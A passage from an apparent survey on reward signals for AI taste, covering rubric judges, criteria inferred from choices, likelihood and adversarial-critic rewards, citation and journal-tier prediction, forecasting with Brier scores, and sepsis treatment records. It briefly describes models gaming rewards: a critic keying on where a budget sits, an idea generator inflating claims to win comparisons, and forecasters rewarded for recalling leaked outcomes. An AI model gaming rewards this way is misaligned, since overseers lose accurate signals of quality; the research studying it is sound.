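A rubric written from the question alone lowered accuracy by about 12 or 13 points on both benchmarks. Ties may explain some of the drop, since two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score. When GPT-4o saw sample answers before writing the rubric, judging with the rubric still predicted people's choices slightly less well than judging without one. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters showed the same pattern on people's choices. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write better rubrics.

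To build the refined rubrics, GPT-4o first drafted criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples met a criterion, it split that criterion into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The system discarded duplicates and any criterion that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This last filter is risky because it would also remove a criterion for something the weak model did better. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

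A longer list helps only if the criteria make different mistakes. In the analysis by Shen and colleagues, the limit on the judge's error rate falls as this ratio rises:

(w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The top of the ratio measures how strongly the weighted criteria point towards the better answer, and the bottom measures the variation in their combined errors. If 20 equally good criteria have errors that correlate at 0.5, the ratio is only about as high as it would be for two independent ones. A reviewer who lists "clear", "well organised" and "easy to follow" may therefore have written down little more than one criterion. Shen and colleagues chose weights that reduce this double counting, which improved accuracy further.

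These results suggest that the bad rubrics failed largely because of how GPT-4o wrote them. JudgeBench mostly tests correctness, so the 13-point loss there is weak evidence about whether taste can be put into words. On people's choices, where taste matters more, a better rubric turned a loss into a gain of 6.6 points. At Bridgewater, too, the investors' written instructions supplied most of what the frontier models lacked. People may be able to put more of their judgement into words than they expect, particularly when they have examples in front of them.

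A criterion can also name a quality without defining it. A judge that recognises clear plots can use the criterion "The story has a clear plot structure", even though a program couldn't apply it as a rule. The rubric lists what to assess, and the judge supplies the tacit part. This weakens the objection, because a reviewer doesn't have to reduce her judgement to rules. However, it works only if the judge already has the judgement that the criterion calls for. A funder could add "asks a question worth answering" to its rubric, but a judge with poor scientific taste would apply it badly.

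### Recovering criteria from choices

Another approach is to infer an expert's criteria from her choices. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) does this in two stages. In the first, a language model looks at each pair of answers and proposes criteria that might explain the person's choice. The system checks whether a judge using those criteria would choose the same answer, and if not, the model revises them. This produces a large pool of criteria, many of which are specific to one pair or nearly identical to others. The second stage selects a small set that covers as much of the pool as possible, using a measure that gives little credit for repetition.

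*Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, an informal review, reports that 70 preference pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to outperform fully trained reward models. The system put the criteria in the judge's prompt and did not train the judge. So few pairs can be enough because the language model has already learned many plausible reasons for preferring one answer to another, and the pairs are needed only to identify which ones apply.

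The expert never has to explain her choices, but several criteria may fit them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the marks on each criterion determine which answer wins, but can't be recovered from the winner alone. Suppose she chooses the odd result over the dataset. She might prefer unexplained findings, or she might prefer cheaper projects. More choices will distinguish the two only if they include an expensive project on an unexplained finding or a cheap one on a familiar problem. If unexplained findings always come with small budgets, the system could infer the wrong criterion and still predict every past choice.

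Comments on particular passages can narrow down the explanations. An expert can usually point to a weak paragraph and say what bothers her, even if she couldn't state a general rule. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' margin notes on documents. A model drafts a rubric from the notes, uses it to predict which passages the experts would comment on and what they would write, and revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong.

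Criteria can also come from comparing responses during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses from the model being trained and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the original rubric missed. This improved results by up to eight percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. Those rubrics had evidently left out things that mattered, and comparing responses made it possible to put at least some of them into words.

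Recovering criteria from choices can make an expert's biases visible, though it does not remove them. If reviewers consistently favour famous laboratories, a reward model will learn that preference, but it will be hard to find among billions of parameters. A recovered rubric might state it as a criterion, which the funder could then delete. However, the method can miss preferences that the language model has no words for. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did not need names for them, but a judge can only use a criterion that has been put into words.

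## Learning from examples of good work

A rubric can contain only what somebody has put into words, but finished work also reflects an expert's unstated judgement about what to write and what to leave out. Funders have archives of strong proposals, and publishers and journals have good novels and papers. Nobody has scored these texts, so to use them in reinforcement learning, a trainer has to derive a reward from the texts themselves.

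### What imitation copies

Imitating an expert through supervised fine-tuning needs no reward. The training makes each word of the expert's text more probable, given the words before it. But the text leaves out the options she considered and rejected, and her reasons for rejecting them. For example, if strong research proposals often begin by repeating an earlier experiment, the model learns to begin that way, but the proposals don't explain when repeating an experiment would waste money.

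A model could reason before it writes, but the archive of expert answers contains no reasoning for it to imitate. One workaround is to have the model invent an explanation for each answer and then train it on both. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Training a small model on the answers alone raised its accuracy from 2.0% to 40.7%, while training it on the invented explanations as well raised it to only 12.5%.

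Imitation can also make a model worse. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a model to write the next chapter of a book by imitating 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. The model repeated itself badly. Even after the researchers cut the worst repetition, readers preferred the original model's chapters about 85% of the time. Gurung and Lapata suspect that the model overfitted and that far more books would have helped.

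### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the expert's text

The archive can still be used to score reasoning that the model produces itself. The model reasons about a question, the trainer puts the expert's answer in place of the model's, and the reward is how probable the model finds that answer. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method VeriFree, the reward is

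R = π(y* | x, z)

where x is the question, z the model's reasoning and y* the expert's answer. If only one answer is correct, R equals the average reward that a perfect checker would give after that reasoning. Suppose one attempt at 17 × 24 leaves the model with an 80% chance of writing 408, and another leaves it with a 10% chance. A checker would see one answer from each and return 1 or 0. VeriFree returns 0.8 and 0.1, which are right on average and vary less.

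VeriFree also trains the model to write the expert's answer, but weights this part of the update by R. Suppose the model's reasoning ends with seven apples when the correct answer is six. Some earlier methods would still train it to write "six" at full strength, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Weighting by R makes this update small because "six" is improbable after such reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a separate model as the checker.

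The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, which makes it a poor score for long answers. If each word of a 200-word summary had a probability of one half, the whole summary would have a probability below 1 in 10⁶⁰. One unexpected synonym can also change the product a great deal. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the word probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any reasoning, so that an easily guessed answer receives little reward.

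This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%, slightly above the 52.6% it reached with a rule-based checker. When Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on the same model, it reached 49.4%. These benchmarks have known answers, so the results show that likelihood can replace a checker, but they don't show whether it can teach taste.

Gurung and Lapata's work on stories is a closer test. Their reasoning model reads material about a book and writes a plan for the next chapter, and a frozen copy of the original model writes the chapter from the plan. The reward depends on how much the plan helps the frozen copy to predict the chapter that the author really wrote. They measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a text is less surprising. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely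 words. The improvement from plan a is

I = 100 × (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x))

where x is the material about the book and y the real chapter. A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 has I = 1.5. The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 from there up to 1, 0.9 from 1 up to 2, and 1 from 2 upwards. Before training, the plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, by 0.06% on average.

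People who work in creative writing then compared chapters from four books that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Trained planner compared with | Preferred the trained planner's chapter |
|---|---|
| Model that imitated chapters | 90.0% |
| Untrained model, no plan | 76.5% |
| Untrained model, with its own plan | 64.7% |

Each comparison used only 20 pairs, so the 64.7% could easily be chance. Across 60 judgements, Gurung and Lapata found a correlation of 0.33 between the improvement in perplexity and the readers' preferences, so the reward is only a rough measure of quality. The model also received a synopsis of the coming chapter, about 7% of the chapter's length, so the chapter's author had already decided what should happen and the model learned to fill in the details. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any model's version.

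A plan might also earn reward by being vague. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with another randomly chosen chapter, apparently to discourage plans like "the chapter is interesting". Such a plan fits any chapter about equally well, so it should earn little reward from the comparison.

Likelihood rewards did poorly on poetry. Cai and colleagues trained a model with these rewards and had GPT-5 compare its poems with experts' poems. The model won 3.9% of the comparisons, up from 1.2% before training. One probable reason is that planning can't make one particular poem likely when thousands of others would suit the request. Gurung and Lapata's synopsis narrowed the possibilities more than a theme alone does for a poem.

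### Rewarding the model for passing as an expert

Another approach trains a second system, the critic, to tell expert work from the model's, and rewards the model when the critic classifies its work as an expert's. The model therefore doesn't have to predict the expert's exact words. Generative adversarial imitation learning introduced this approach in 2016. *Escaping the Verifier* adapts it to reasoning language models in a method called RARO.

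In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and decides whether an expert or the model wrote it. As the model improves, the critic ends up guessing and the rewards become mostly noise. RARO instead shows the critic an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question and allows it to declare a tie. These are the rewards with settings that worked well on mathematics problems:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Model's reward |
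|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer as the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the model's answer as the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A critic learns whatever currently distinguishes the model's answers from the experts', and the model learns to remove those differences. One language model fills both roles, each trained with a version of GRPO. The critic can also declare a tie, which is the better choice when it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. It keeps training on the model's old answers, to stop the model from returning to faults that the critic no longer detects.

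Cai and colleagues compared RARO with the other methods on Countdown, on DeepMath (a set of general mathematics problems) and on poetry.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model | DeepMath, 7-billion-parameter model | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
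| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | none exists |

On Countdown, the critic was almost as useful as a real checker. That may be because a sum that doesn't come to 24 is the surest sign that an expert didn't write it, so a critic learning to tell the model's answers from an expert's also learns to spot wrong answers. The poetry result is the most relevant to taste, but only GPT-5 judged the poems, not people.

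The most reliable way to tell a model's research proposals from the strong ones in an archive may have nothing to do with the research. If the archive proposals all put the budget in section four and the model puts it in section five, the critic can earn full reward by checking the section number. The model then learns to move the budget, and the critic has to find another difference. Repeating this might eventually lead to differences that matter, such as the choice of question. But a critic that can't recognise a good question will start declaring ties once the surface differences are gone, even though the proposals may still differ in quality. Every proposal then gets the same reward, and the model stops learning.

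The critic's ability limits what the model can learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

### Correcting judges that prefer machine writing

In September 2026, researchers at Meta reported that LLM judges often prefer a model's writing to an expert's. Their full account, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes removing one section, such as the introduction, from computer science papers and asking a model to write a replacement of similar length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges chose the model's section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

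Meta treats these verdicts as mistakes because it assumes that a section from a well-written paper is better than a model's replacement. The first rubrics do suggest a mistake, since they were long checklists of the paper's contents. They rewarded sections that retold the whole paper and penalised authors for deliberate omissions. But Meta reports no blind test in which people compared the originals with the replacements.

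To correct the judges, the researchers tried to improve the instructions a language model follows when writing each rubric. They scored the instructions by how far the average mark for human sections exceeded the average for the model's. They gave a second language model this gap and the worst failures, and it revised the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They used only 52 sections, from eight papers for revising the instructions and five for testing them. Over seven revisions, the gap on the test papers rose from −4.2 to a peak of 2.76, mostly because the model's sections lost marks. The new rubrics rewarded concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

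The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO to score well on the new rubrics. After one round, they made a second set that targeted the trained model's remaining faults and trained it again. They used a third set only for testing. The table shows GPT-5.6's marks for paper sections, on a scale where the human originals score 10.

| Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
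|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training taught the model to satisfy the first set of rubrics but made it score much worse on the second. The second round fixed this. The model never trained on the third set, so its rise from 8.4 to 9.6 there is the best evidence of real improvement. Li and colleagues rank every writer by its lowest score on the three sets, which puts their model ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by 9.6 to 9.4. The two are tied on the third set.

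One round of training raised the model's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, and the next best model scored 6.8. Its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Meta thinks the judge used in training was too weak for that task.

One test suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text, because the human originals' lead over GPT-5.6 depended on how well the paper was written. They led by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. But the rubrics did not capture a large change in style. In the stories, training raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Adding a program-computed reward for matching the human statistics brought the model's average down to 20 without changing the rubric score. A critic looking for signs of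 machine writing would probably have noticed the long sentences.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work on X, claiming that they had "solved the AI slop problem", slop being fluent but poor machine writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the claim rested on 38 human judgements. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times. These margins are too large to be chance. However, the judges had developed the method, and they compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with the experts' originals.

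### Work better than the examples

A likelihood reward measures only how well the model's reasoning predicts the proposal that the expert wrote. The model therefore gets no credit for writing a proposal that is better than anything in the funder's archive but of a different kind.

A critic would count the difference against the proposal. If half of the texts that a critic reads come from experts, the chance that an expert wrote text y is

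p_E(y) / (p_E(y) + p_π(y))

where p_E(y) is the probability that an expert would write y and p_π(y) the probability that the model would. If no expert would write such a proposal, the top of the fraction is zero. A perfect critic would therefore give it no reward, however good it was, while a less accurate critic might let it through.

Meta's rubrics seem more promising, because a judge can apply them to any text and a model can score above the human originals. But the revision process favours criteria on which experts beat the model. If the model were better than the experts at planning for a failed replication, a criterion rewarding such plans would narrow the experts' lead. The process would then tend to drop that criterion, or even start treating the plans as unnecessary detail.

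The archive also reflects the funder's choices, and some proposals that persuaded a panel led to poor research. Because TD-Gammon was rewarded for winning, it found unconventional ways to play some opening rolls, and leading players later adopted them. A critic trained on those players' earlier games would have marked the same moves as machine-made.

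## Training on outcomes that arrive late

A funder that has kept its files for twenty years can train a model on old proposals whose results it already knows, instead of waiting three years for the next result. It can show the model only what the reviewers saw at the time and reward it for predicting what happened. The result serves as a hindsight label, which uses later events to label an earlier decision. Once the result is on file, a trainer can score any number of predictions against it immediately. Results can also reveal where the panel was wrong, which an archive of admired proposals can't do.

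### Predicting which paper wins more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this to research papers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, first trains a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers collected more citations. It then trains a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas that Scientific Judge ranks higher.

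The training pairs came from 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a server for research preprints. Both papers in a pair belonged to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, because citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations was excluded, for example, because the lead is only 20%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

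The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons about them and names a winner. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each pair. This gives a verifiable reward for a quality that can't itself be verified. The table shows order-consistent accuracy for a judge with 30 billion parameters, where guessing would score 25%.

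| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period (1,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media (599 pairs) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |

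The result on 2025 papers matters most, because a language model's ordinary training data may include information about how successful older papers were. The original model came out at the end of July 2025, so its training data can't include papers posted later. On the 194 pairs from September to December, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

Tong and colleagues also trained a judge on computer science papers alone. Its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, and on mathematics from 79.9% to 83.3%. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to other fields. The judge trained on every field reached 81.2% in physics, but it also had nearly ten times as many training pairs, so its higher accuracy may not come entirely from training on physics papers.

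Recognising famous groups or popular topics does not explain all of the judge's improvement. The judge never sees authors' names, but a distinctive subject could reveal them. To test both explanations, the researchers built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, and another 245 in which the two papers had similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs.

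Many of the test pairs were easy, though. In the main test, the winner had at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. The ICLR pairs matched papers from the top tenth of reviewers' scores with papers from the bottom tenth, with a typical gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. A funder can usually tell its best proposals from its worst without help, and needs help mainly when it can't decide between two.

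### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. For each paper it writes eight ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every pair of them. As with the stories that Motwani and colleagues compared in pairs, an idea's reward is its win rate,

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) Σ s(oᵢ, oⱼ)

where G is the number of ideas, the sum runs over all the other ideas, and s(oᵢ, oⱼ) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71.

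Tong and colleagues tested the result by having three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on whether the trained thinker's idea or the untrained model's had more potential. They also trained a second thinker the same way, but with a judge that had never learned from citations.

| Papers to follow up | Wins after training with Scientific Judge | Wins after training with the untrained judge |
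|---|---|---|
| 200 from January to July 2025 | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| 200 from August to December 2025 | 83.0% | 70.5% |

An idea no better than the untrained model's would win half the time. The untrained judge, an ordinary language model, therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement over that baseline in the first row and nearly two-thirds in the second. Learning from citations added between 8.5 and 12.5 points.

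The three voters, like the judge, were asked which paper would have the higher citation count. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of real pairs, but those abstracts described actual results. An abstract for an imaginary project can include any claim, and a model rewarded for winning comparisons may learn to make bigger claims. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the 81.5% measures only how promising other language models rated them.

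### What citations and journals reward

Citations reflect more than the quality of an idea. People cite a paper because they used its software, because a prominent journal published it or because they know its authors. If the funder's dataset project succeeded, every team that used the dataset would cite it. The odd result might matter more to science but be cited only by the few laboratories able to follow it up. A judge trained on citations could therefore learn to favour datasets in general.

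Timing also distorts the citation counts. Tong and colleagues define impact over a paper's whole life, but their counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the oldest of those papers had been out for about 18 months. They acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential later. Some fields also have better records than others of how people received the work. Fan and colleagues note that computer science conferences publish their reviews, whereas quantum researchers have little more than votes on the website SciRate.

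Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations accumulate long after an editor has to decide, so they use the editors' decisions instead. An "institutional trace" is the record of what a field published and in which tier of journal. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. A language model reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave its question and theoretical framing but not its results, authors or journal. The researchers fine-tuned small models on a few thousand pitches per field and had them predict the tiers of articles published after June 2025.

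The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the researchers could also recruit people to try the same task.

| Who predicted the tier of 120 management articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models from early 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
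| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The editors' figure leaves out 31 articles on which their votes tied. Fine-tuning, which here means training the model to output the tier without any reasoning, clearly beat reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues suggest that tacit judgement suffers when a model must put it into words, which fits the LitBench result on Reddit stories. But Scientific Judge also reasons before answering, and reinforcement learning worked well for it. It was trained on 720,341 pairs, compared with 4,479 pitches in management, and it chose between two papers rather than among four tiers. One reinforcement learning run in one field is too little evidence to show that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such judgements.

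It's also unclear how much of the 59.2% reflects taste. Each journal favours certain subjects, so a model might learn which subjects go with which tier. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models scored near chance, and would have done better if surface features revealed the tier. This reply is weak, because a model can't use even an obvious feature until it has learned which tier the feature goes with. When Gong and colleagues replaced the pitches with shorter statements, one fine-tuned model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, apparently because it had relied on details of the longer pitches. Models trained on management articles also did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32.4% and 37.9%.

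When shown two management pitches at once, GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher tier 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% of the time with it. Two of the frontier models that did badly at naming tiers also got 77% to 79% of these pairs right. They could rank ideas fairly well, so their low scores came mainly from not knowing where management journals draw the lines between tiers. The human experts had a similar problem, since they agreed moderately well about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which tier a pitch belonged to.

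In the 10% of cases where they were most confident, the fine-tuned models were right 94.6% of the time across the eight fields. The experts' confidence, by contrast, barely predicted whether they were right, much as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. A funder could therefore let a model judge the proposals it is most confident about and leave the rest to the panel.

But a journal's decision is itself a judgement rather than an outcome, so a model trained on it inherits the editors' biases, including the preference for incremental over novel work that Gong and colleagues mention. Citation counts and journal tiers also exist only for published work, so neither provides outcomes for the ideas that everyone turned down, which is the gap Einhorn and Hogarth described.

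### Forecasting and the Brier score

Forecasting avoids most of these problems. A question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in June?" has a definite answer that becomes known whatever the forecaster predicted. Prediction markets supply many such questions. On Polymarket, for example, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price gives the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

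The usual score is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a project's result really has a 70% chance of replicating, and four forecasters give different probabilities.

| Forecast | Score if it replicates | Score if it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
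| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who says 100% gets the best score most of the time but the worst on average. If the true chance is q, the average score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is luck that no forecaster can remove, so a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability. The trainer never needs to know q, because averaging scores over many questions still rewards honest forecasts.

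*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative of this score as a reward. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Later runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

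Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 10%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the 0% forecast earns 0.01 more reward. The other time it earns 0.19 less, so 10% is the better forecast on average. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the 0% forecast gets an advantage of 1 nine times and −1 once, which pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, though some answers became gibberish until the researchers added penalties for it.

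They got their best results by using ReMax and combining predictions over seven samples. ReMax is a related method that subtracts an estimate of the expected reward but does not divide. The table gives scores on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
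| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model's forecasts also contained some information that the prices lacked. In simulated trading, one-share bets on every question made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions where market prices implied a 40% to 60% chance.

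### Keeping the answer out

A backtest, which replays old questions as if they were new, is invalid if the model can find out what happened, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage would also spoil training, because the model would be rewarded for finding or remembering answers rather than for judging evidence.

Outcomes can leak into a forecasting dataset in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher in June collects resolved questions of the form "Will this minister resign before December?" If a minister is still in office, the question hasn't resolved yet, so every question in the collection has the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions originally due to close before they assembled the data. They also made sure that every test forecast came after the last training outcome, and had another model flag headlines that revealed information nobody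 should have had at the time of the forecast. They trained the forecasting model on each question only once, because a second pass taught it the outcomes themselves.

Models that search the web need stronger protection. The search tools in *AlphaBet* (2026) exclude any article published after the forecast date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) retrieves only news published at least a month before the question resolves. According to its abstract, even with this restriction, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on questions generated from news predicted outcomes about as well as GPT-OSS 120B, an open model about fifteen times its size.

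In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search during training, so that the reward could also improve how it gathers evidence. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing. All of the questions resolved after the model was released. They screened every search result with a list of banned sites, a filter on publication dates, and another language model that checked for hints of the outcome. Training nearly halved the number of searches per question and cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

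The trained model, which uses three billion parameters at a time, scored 0.254 (lower is better). This was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a large Anthropic model, at about a twentieth of the cost. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so neither model did better than a forecaster with no information. The questions were hard, because the researchers excluded those on which the market was nearly certain and hid the market price. The leak filter may also have removed too much. In one published example, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, so the model reasoned largely from material about the 2024 election.

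The forecasting company Mantic probably produced the strongest result from this line of work in 2026. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training raised GPT-OSS 120B's tournament score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. Higher scores are better, and giving every question the same probability, based on how often similar questions had resolved yes, would score 22.3. Good evidence matters as much as training. Afifi and colleagues describe a study by Jeen and colleagues in which the same model gained about seven points from training when its prompt included research on the question, but only three without it.

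The surest protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a continuous stream of such questions and bases its reward on the real outcomes. Training then has to wait for those outcomes again, which is tolerable for next week's news but not for a three-year project. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by using the current market price as the correct answer. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained to match it learns traders' collective opinion, including their mistakes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has a language model grade forecasts against a rubric, so the reward is again based on an opinion instead of the outcome.

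By 2026, AI forecasters were better than most people but not clearly better than the best. The forum post *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* gives a Brier score of 0.101 for the highest-ranked language model in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record. (These questions were evidently easier than the Polymarket ones, so the scores are not comparable.) In the spring 2026 cup on Metaculus, a forecasting site, a general-purpose model with access to news came 33rd among 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. Thinking Machines reports that the best specialised systems now rival the top human entrants. But when Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, none reliably beat it.

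These forecasts mostly look weeks or months ahead, but a funder needs to look years ahead. Training on the funder's old proposals also risks leakage, because the model may have already read papers from any project old enough to have a known result. Projects recent enough to avoid this problem have no results yet. The funder could ask questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether a pilot experiment will replicate within three months. The answers would provide feedback on how well the reviewer predicts whether an experiment will work, but not on how well it judges whether the experiment is worth doing.

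### When the decision changes the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an interest rate, which doesn't change the rate, a treatment affects whether a patient lives. Medical records, like the funder's, therefore contain no outcome for the option that nobody chose.

The best-known attempt to learn from such records is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and drugs called vasopressors, but they disagree about the doses. The researchers divided the records of about 17,000 admissions into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.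 The program estimated the value of each combination in each state and recommended the one with the highest value. In separate records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

This comparison can mislead because doctors give strong treatment to the patients who need it most. Here is an invented example with 200 patients and a drug that works.

| | Died with the drug | Died without it |
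|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug reduces deaths in both groups, but it appears to increase them overall because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. A program can correct for this if it has data on how ill each patient was, but not for anything the doctor noticed that nobody recorded, such as how the patient looked. Tacit judgement is especially likely to leave this gap, because doctors can't record a cue they don't know they are using.

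Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used sepsis to explain this problem and a second one. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, researchers give most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. With one decision every four hours, three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. If the doctors and the policy agreed 70% of the time, independently at each step, all 18 decisions would match for about one patient in 600. The estimate would then depend on fewer than 30 of the original 17,000 admissions. Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients made clinical sense.

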